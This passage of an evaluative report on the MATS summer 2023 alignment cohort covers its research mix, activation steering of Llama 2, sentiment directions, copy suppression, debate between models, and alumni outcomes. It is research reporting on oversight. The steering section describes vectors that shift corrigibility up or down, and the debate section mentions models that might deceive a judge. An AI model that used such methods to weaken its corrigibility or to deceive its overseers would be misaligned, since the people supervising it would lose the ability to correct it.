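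One reader thought the shares partly confirmed a worry that MATS favoured research with quick, easily measured results over more speculative and neglected work. The reader called this "Goodhart-ing", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. Someone asked how large the shares would be without this problem, and the suggested answer was perhaps half their size or less, especially for evaluations.

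The organisers disagreed, saying that MATS was mainly a programme for "prosaic" alignment, meaning research on AI systems much like today's, and that projects which frequently "touch reality" often had the highest expected value. They also pointed to more speculative work in the cohort, such as agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act.

Neither side could show what the right mix was. Funders' preferences partly shaped MATS's choice of mentors, but probably had little effect through rejections, since MATS turned away few would-be mentors. They could have had more influence on how MATS divided its limited places between mentors, or on who offered to mentor in the first place.

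### Which papers belong to the cohort

In its appeal to donors, MATS names seven papers by its scholars without saying which cohort they came from. Only four of them are on its page for summer 2023. That page also includes papers that scholars wrote with many other people, so not all the work on it is the cohort's. One paper, on a test of hazardous knowledge in language models, has more than 50 authors, and MATS names only one as a scholar from the cohort.

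Four papers have better evidence behind them, either in their acknowledgements or in the researchers' earlier posts.

### Steering Llama 2

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) showed how to make a language model more or less likely to exhibit a particular behavior without retraining it. The paper almost certainly belongs on MATS's page for the cohort, though it isn't listed there. Nina Panickssery had already published two posts on the idea, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* and *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, and labelled both as work from the summer 2023 cohort. MATS also names four of the people who wrote the paper as fellows, but doesn't give their cohort.

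The method uses a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The researchers took multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other showed its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer at the end, and recorded the activations at the answer. The average difference is the "steering vector":

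$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\left[a_L(p,c_+)-a_L(p,c_-)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $p$ is a question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are its two answers, and $a_L$ gives the activations at layer $L$. Only the answer differs within each pair, so most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. The researchers then added a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model wrote its response. A positive multiple should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it.

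They tried this on seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 Chat. In the version with 13 billion parameters, adding the vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept changes, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 57% to 83%. Subtracting it lowered the probability to 45%. The vector also added to the effect of written instructions. With a prompt encouraging corrigibility, the probability was 79%, and adding the vector raised it to 93%. Sycophancy was an exception in this test. Adding its vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 63% to 60%.

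Panickssery and colleagues concluded that steering did little damage to the model's general abilities, which they measured with two-option questions from a broad knowledge test. The score stayed close to its normal 63% for most vectors, but it fell to 57% when they subtracted the hallucination vector, as a developer would want to do to reduce hallucination. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

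Alex Turner, one of the researchers, made the stronger claim in a post, *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, that the method beat finetuning (further training on examples). Readers correctly pointed out that finetuning had already reduced sycophancy to about zero in the test, which left steering nothing to improve. Turner replied, also correctly, that the result therefore didn't refute his prediction that the benefits of the two methods would add up. The experiment couldn't settle the question, and he offered to run a harder test.

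The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identified a major limitation of the method, that it doesn't account for how strongly the model already shows the behaviour. In 2026, *Playing Devil's Advocate* still described the method as the standard way to reduce sycophancy, but found that an alternative preserved accuracy better when the user was right.

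### Sentiment and copy suppression

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) acknowledge SERI MATS for funding, lodging and office space during two months in Berkeley. They found that language models represent positive and negative sentiment largely along a single direction in their activations. They could find this direction with as few as 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives.

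To test whether a model used this direction, the researchers erased it while the model classified film reviews that it normally got right. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would get 50%, the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. Erasing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model seems to use them to store a summary of the words before them.

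How well the direction works on ordinary text depends on how researchers find it. In another test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a review's value along the direction with the value from a review with the opposite sentiment. This flipped the model's answer 53.5% of the time with a direction they had trained to change the answer, but only 12% to 17% of the time with directions from simpler methods. But training can find a route to the answer that the model doesn't normally use, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in another paper that MATS lists for the cohort. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one direction may not capture sentiment fully, as Tigges and colleagues had suspected.

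McDougall, Conmy and colleagues name the summer 2023 programme in the acknowledgements of *Copy Suppression* (2023) and thank LISA for workspace. They studied one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Attention heads are components that move information between words. When the input is "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, finds the earlier "love" and lowers the probability of repeating it, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

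The researchers then removed everything the head did except this behaviour, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They compared that with the movement when they removed the head's direct effect entirely:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1-\frac{D_{\text{behaviour kept}}}{D_{\text{all removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

$D$ is the average difference from the model's normal predictions, so 100% would mean that copy suppression explained the head's entire effect. This is an unusually complete explanation of one component, but the model is tiny by current standards, and the researchers couldn't say exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

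Researchers often remove part of a model to see what it does, but other parts can compensate and hide the damage. The finding helps explain this compensation. If researchers remove the heads that copy a word, the suppressing heads have nothing left to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that this explained 39% of the compensation in one narrow task.

### Debate between models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) studies how someone could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. MATS funded two of the ten researchers, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, for part of the project. Hughes ran the experiments with language model judges, and Valentine ran those with human judges.

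Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. After three rounds, the judge chose an answer. For comparison, the researchers tested "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge can read the story |
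|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The last figure for people comes from an earlier study and probably understates how well they would do on these questions.

When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, the judge became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy, where a single consultant argued without an opponent to expose its mistakes. In the debates, persuasive skill helped the debater with the true answer more than the one with the false answer.

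The result depends heavily on the genuine quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. Khan and colleagues also note that the debaters differed from the judges only in what they had read, and that training had already inclined these models towards honesty. A system that reasons better than its judge, or tries to deceive it, would be a harder test.

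### What alumni did next

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, the last of which was summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working in alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% in independent research. Since joining the programme, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

The survey doesn't give separate career results for summer 2023. Of the 72 respondents, 78% (56 people) worked in alignment. The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked in alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. People who had left the field were probably less likely to answer, so the real figure may well be below 78%.

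There is also no comparison group. MATS chose these people from a large pool partly for their promise as researchers, and half of the summer 2023 scholars said they might have done independent research that summer anyway. Following applicants who narrowly missed a place would show much better what MATS added. Of the alumni respondents, 78% said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS.

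The 29% doing independent research also had less security than the 78% figure suggests, since many such researchers live on grants. After years of applying for AI safety jobs, one alumnus wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me now".

MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on making AI more capable, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Two more had replied too late to be included in the main results. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies in any role, MATS said it was researching where each alumnus had ended up and would publish the results separately. It does not seem to have published a breakdown for the summer 2023 cohort.

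Panickssery and Meg Tong both listed Anthropic as their affiliation in the steering paper. Panickssery now works there on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and also collaborates with safety researchers through MATS. It isn't clear which of the survey's categories that job fits.
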